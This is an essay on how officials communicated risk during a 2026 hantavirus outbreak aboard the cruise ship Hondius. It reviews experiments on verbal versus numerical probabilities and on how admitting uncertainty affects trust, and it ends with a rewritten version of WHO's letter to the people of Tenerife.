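Several statements in May needed that caveat. Goodman reports in *Hantavirus is not Covid-19, but ‘calm-mongering’ risks triggering post-Covid anxiety* that a WHO spokesperson told Sky News "the control is effective" once measures were in place on the ship. David Berger, a doctor who had worked for the same cruise company, objected that any measure looks effective for the first few days when symptoms take weeks to appear. He was right, since only about 2.5% of infected people fall ill within a week.

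Officials also overstated how much contact the virus needs. On 7 May, Tedros said spread between people was associated with close and prolonged contact, and that this seemed true on the ship. But Goodman reports that one person in the 2018 outbreak caught the virus after a quick hello on the way to a restroom. The passenger who took over as the ship's doctor said some patients had shared only communal spaces with infected people. Jeanne Marrazzo, who heads the Infectious Diseases Society of America, handled this better, also on 7 May, when she warned that "what we know might change tomorrow".

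Finally, Sandman addressed the mismatch between officials' words and actions. The public heard that there was nothing to worry about while watching people in protective suits take healthy passengers to a quarantine hospital in Nebraska. He suggested that officials say openly that they were taking more precautions than they thought necessary, because experts had underreacted to COVID and might be wrong again.

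WHO gave a good explanation for its precautions, but in a technical bulletin. On 27 May it listed its reasons for aiming at "total containment" despite a low global risk, including the severity of the illness, the fairly small burden of the extra measures and uncertainty about how the virus spreads.

Sandman's word for strict quarantine, "overreacting", seems a poor choice. The Argument's *Hantavirus incompetence* guesses that about one in 100 outbreaks of hantavirus spreading between people will involve an unusually contagious variant, and describes lax quarantine as "probably fine, but in expectation quite bad". If that is right, strict quarantine was the correct response, and an official who calls it an overreaction gives critics an argument for doing less next time.

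### The case for plain reassurance

Jay Bhattacharya, the acting director of CDC, told CNN, "We don't want to cause a public panic over this", as quoted in The Fulcrum. This worry is reasonable, because many people see only a headline, which can easily turn "we can't rule out a mutation" into "officials fear the virus has mutated". Rumours about engineered viruses and miracle drugs were already circulating.

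The University of Leeds' *Hantavirus is not the next pandemic* argues that years of presenting outbreaks as possible pandemics have taught people to expect one from every new outbreak. On this view, officials who keep mentioning the worst case add to the fear they then have to calm.

Céline Gounder, an infectious disease specialist, thought silence was the bigger problem. In *Hantavirus is not COVID. The real problem is the communication void*, she complained that American clinicians received no federal health alert until a Friday afternoon, just before the passengers flew home. When officials are silent, other people fill the gap. Critics attacked those who tried to fill it responsibly as both too alarmist and too reassuring, sometimes within the same hour, according to theunbiasedscipod in *2020 is haunting us, and hantavirus is the séance*.

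These are claims about how people react to messages, and psychologists have tested several of them.

### Experiments on words and numbers

David Budescu and colleagues (2014) asked people in 24 countries, using 17 languages, to read sentences from reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The sentences contained phrases such as "very unlikely", and participants gave the probability they thought each phrase conveyed. Their answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when they could look up its definitions. Putting the numerical range next to the phrase in the sentence worked better. (The IPCC uses "very unlikely" for anything below 10%, whereas WHO's manual uses it for anything below 5%, so even two United Nations bodies don't mean the same thing by it.)

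Words can be even more misleading when the risk is tiny. Peter Knapp, Theo Raynor and Dianne Berry (2004) told 120 heart patients about side effects of their statins. The chance of one side effect, inflammation of the pancreas, was 0.04%. Patients who read that it was "rare" put the chance at 18% on average, while those who read the number put it at 2.1%, which was still far too high.

Avoiding numbers to keep people calm may have the opposite effect. An official who says "very unlikely" and means one in 10,000 may leave many listeners thinking of 5 or 10%. Adding adverbs probably doesn't help. In Infection Control Today (2026), a clinician described the likelihood of a hantavirus pandemic as "very, very, very low", which could mean almost anything below 5%.

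The format of the number also matters. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage argue for *natural frequencies*, which are counts of people in a group. In an experiment published in 1998, they gave 48 doctors problems about what a positive test result means. The doctors solved 10% of the problems correctly when the information was given as percentages and 46% when it was given as natural frequencies.

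The risk that remains after quarantine is also easier to follow as a count of people. Of 1,000 people from a ship like the *Hondius*, 71 are infected and 929 are not. After 42 days, only three of the 71 still feel well. So of the 932 people who feel well, three are infected.

This advantage is well established for problems that combine several probabilities, but it does not necessarily hold for a single small risk. Frequencies can also be more frightening than percentages. Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor (2000) asked forensic clinicians whether they would discharge a psychiatric patient. Of the clinicians who read that similar patients had a 20% chance of committing violence, 21% refused, compared with 41% of those who read that 20 of every 100 similar patients would do so. The second wording probably made them picture the violent patients.

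Forecasters should also make clear which event a probability refers to. Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005) asked pedestrians in five cities what a "30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. Many thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area, and New York was the only city where most people gave the meteorologists' meaning. "A 1% risk from hantavirus" would be even less clear, since it could refer to infection, death or a pandemic.

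### Experiments on uncertainty and trust

Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested whether admitting uncertainty makes people trust a source less, in five experiments with 5,780 people, including readers of the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a verbal warning that the true figure might be higher or lower. The range reduced trust only slightly, and the verbal warning reduced it more.

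The experiments support Sandman's basic point but not quite his method, because his caveat contains no numbers. "About one in 10,000, though it could be several times higher or lower" would probably reduce trust less than "we don't know as much as we wish". It is also more informative. But the experiments were about ordinary statistics, and a frightened reader may react differently to uncertainty about a deadly virus.

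The closest evidence for the argument about rumours comes from Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021), who tested descriptions of a COVID vaccine on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Openly describing the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing to take it, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. If people react to hantavirus messages the same way, vague reassurance may encourage the rumours that officials hope to prevent.

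Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner (2020) ran five survey experiments on COVID science with more than 6,000 Americans. They found that emphasizing the uncertainty of projections reduced trust in some contexts, and that downplaying it could raise support in the short term. But when the projections later changed, that gain shrank or became a loss.

Two other studies tested how errors affect trust. Charlotte Dries and colleagues (2024) had about 800 people read a finding that new evidence later overturned. Readers kept more trust in the communicator if the communicator had acknowledged uncertainty in the original message. In an experiment by Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc (2012), participants decided whether to salt roads before a cold night. Those who saw the probability of freezing as well as the forecast temperature made better decisions and lost less trust after forecast errors.

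Confidence can help officials until it proves wrong, and how often that happens depends on the claim. An official who dismisses 20 outbreaks, each with a 5% chance of becoming serious, has a 64% chance of being badly wrong at least once. If each of the 20 had a one-in-10,000 chance, the figure would be 0.2%. "Not another COVID" was therefore safe to say about the *Hondius*. Claims about details were much riskier, such as that the controls were working or that only prolonged contact was dangerous. A promise that nobody ashore would catch the virus would have had nearly even odds of being wrong.

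Most of these experiments measured reactions minutes after people read something on a screen, and all of them predate the *Hondius* outbreak. They provide stronger evidence for including numbers than for any particular way of expressing uncertainty.

### Writing the message

A message should first make clear who is at risk. ECDC recommended separate messages for sick people aboard, healthy people aboard, health workers and the general public. Healthy passengers needed to know that they could be infected even if they felt well. The same warning sent to everyone without context would have sounded as if the virus were spreading silently through Europe.

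The next step is to give a number, with a comparison. Many people compare a new disease with car accidents, which is usually a mistake. Excluding the possibility of a pandemic, an ordinary person's chance of dying from the *Hondius* outbreak was about the same as an average American's risk from two and a half minutes on the roads. Including it, the risk was equal to about 12 days on the roads. Leaving out a pandemic can therefore make the comparison wrong by a factor of 7,200. The comparison also hides the fact that a pandemic, unlike road accidents, would kill many people at once.

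Past pandemics are a better comparison for a possible pandemic. The world has had five respiratory pandemics since 1918: influenza in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and COVID. That is about one every 22 years, or about a one-in-8,000 chance that a pandemic begins on any given day. A one-in-10,000 chance from the *Hondius* therefore added roughly as much pandemic risk as the world already faces on an ordinary day.

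The message should also say what would change the assessment. AllSides' *The hantavirus outbreak has been well-handled* (12 May 2026) did this clearly, explaining that its author was carrying on as normal and watching for infections outside the original ship group. But a single such infection would have been a poor reason to change the assessment. The forecasts for 8 May gave it a 45% chance if the virus behaved as usual and a 95% chance if it spread easily ashore, so seeing one would have raised the probability of easy spread ashore from 1% to only about 2%. Five or more cases would have raised it to 9%, a much better reason to change the public assessment. Officials should warn people about the first case in advance, so that it doesn't look like a broken promise.

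Readers need to know when the next update will come, even if there is nothing new to report. They also need to know what to do. In May, most people didn't need to do anything different, and it is worth telling them so outright.

Two bloggers did much of this within days of the diagnosis. On 6 May, deplatformdisease (2026), in *Some thoughts on Hantavirus*, called the chance of a pandemic "nonzero, but extremely low", listed the main unknowns and told the public they did not need to change their habits. The next day, gidmk, in *You Probably Don't Need To Stress About Hantavirus*, granted that the similarity to early COVID was eerie, explained which mutations would make the outbreak more worrying and suggested that fewer than 30 people might eventually test positive. Neither blogger gave a probability of a pandemic, but both posts were more informative than simply calling the risk "low".

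Other messages failed in avoidable ways:

- **Mocking the audience.** An article that University of Nebraska Medical Center (2026) reposted told readers that "freaking out" stops being acceptable after the age of 15. Its account of the risk was sensible, but worried readers may not have got that far.
- **Inventing a category.** US officials described the American with conflicting test results as "mildly PCR positive". Jeremy Faust, an emergency doctor, criticized the phrase and added, "They have it." They didn't, so the critic was more wrong than the officials.
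- **Withholding harmless facts.** On 13 May, Fitter declined to say how many Americans were under monitoring, citing privacy. A national total identifies nobody, and refusing to give it makes people wonder how large it is.

### The letter to Tenerife, rewritten

On 9 May, the day before the ship arrived, Tedros (2026) addressed the islanders in *Message by the WHO Director-General to the people of Tenerife*, one of the better official statements of the month. He acknowledged the pain of 2020, described how passengers would travel in sealed vehicles, and promised to come in person. But he gave no probability and did not say what was unknown or what would change WHO's view. He asked people to trust the preparations without explaining why a low risk required such strict ones.

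The version below follows the steps above and uses only what forecasters could have known that day.

> To the people of Tenerife, tomorrow a ship carrying people who may have a deadly virus will reach your island. Many of you will be thinking of COVID, as we are, and you have good reason to question anyone who tells you not to worry. Eight people from the ship have fallen ill and three have died. The danger is real for those who were aboard and for anyone who cares for them without protection. If you have not been aboard and will not be working with the passengers, your own risk is extremely small. Nobody on the ship is reporting symptoms today, but symptoms can take six weeks to appear, so some passengers are probably infected and one could fall ill at any time. Sealed vehicles will take them from the port to their flights, and we recommend 42 days of quarantine for those at high risk. We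 want these strict precautions because we do not know exactly how the virus passes between people, and because a few patients in past outbreaks infected many others. Keeping a few hundred people apart is worth it to make a disaster less likely. We judge the chance that this outbreak becomes a pandemic to be about one in 10,000, though the true figure could be several times higher or lower. The world faces about the same chance of a new pandemic on any ordinary day. More people from the ship will probably fall ill, and a relative or a nurse somewhere may catch the virus too. That would be sad, but it would not mean that we had lost control. We would raise our assessment if five or more people who were never aboard caught the virus, or if such people began to infect others. You do not need to change your plans. We ask anyone who works with the passengers and develops a fever in the next six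 weeks to stay at home and phone their doctor before going in. I will write again on Thursday, whether or not there is news.

Tedros wrote that there were "no symptomatic passengers on board". This was wrong, through no fault of his, because the French passenger had fallen ill the day before. The wording "nobody is reporting symptoms" would have remained true.

Tedros wrote again that Thursday, in *Follow-up message by the WHO Director-General to the people of Tenerife* (Tedros, 2026). He could easily have announced the date in his first letter, so that people knew when to expect news.

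The sentence with the number is the riskiest in the new version. Governments might object to a figure that rests partly on judgement, and newspapers might run it under the headline "WHO admits pandemic possible". Some readers would picture the one outbreak in 10,000 that goes wrong, as the clinicians apparently pictured the violent patients. "Well under 1%" would be easier to defend but much less informative.

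A health agency could test the choice before the next outbreak by showing each version to several hundred people. It could ask them what chance of a pandemic they thought it described and what they planned to do. It could then tell them that a nurse had tested positive and ask whether they still trusted the sender.
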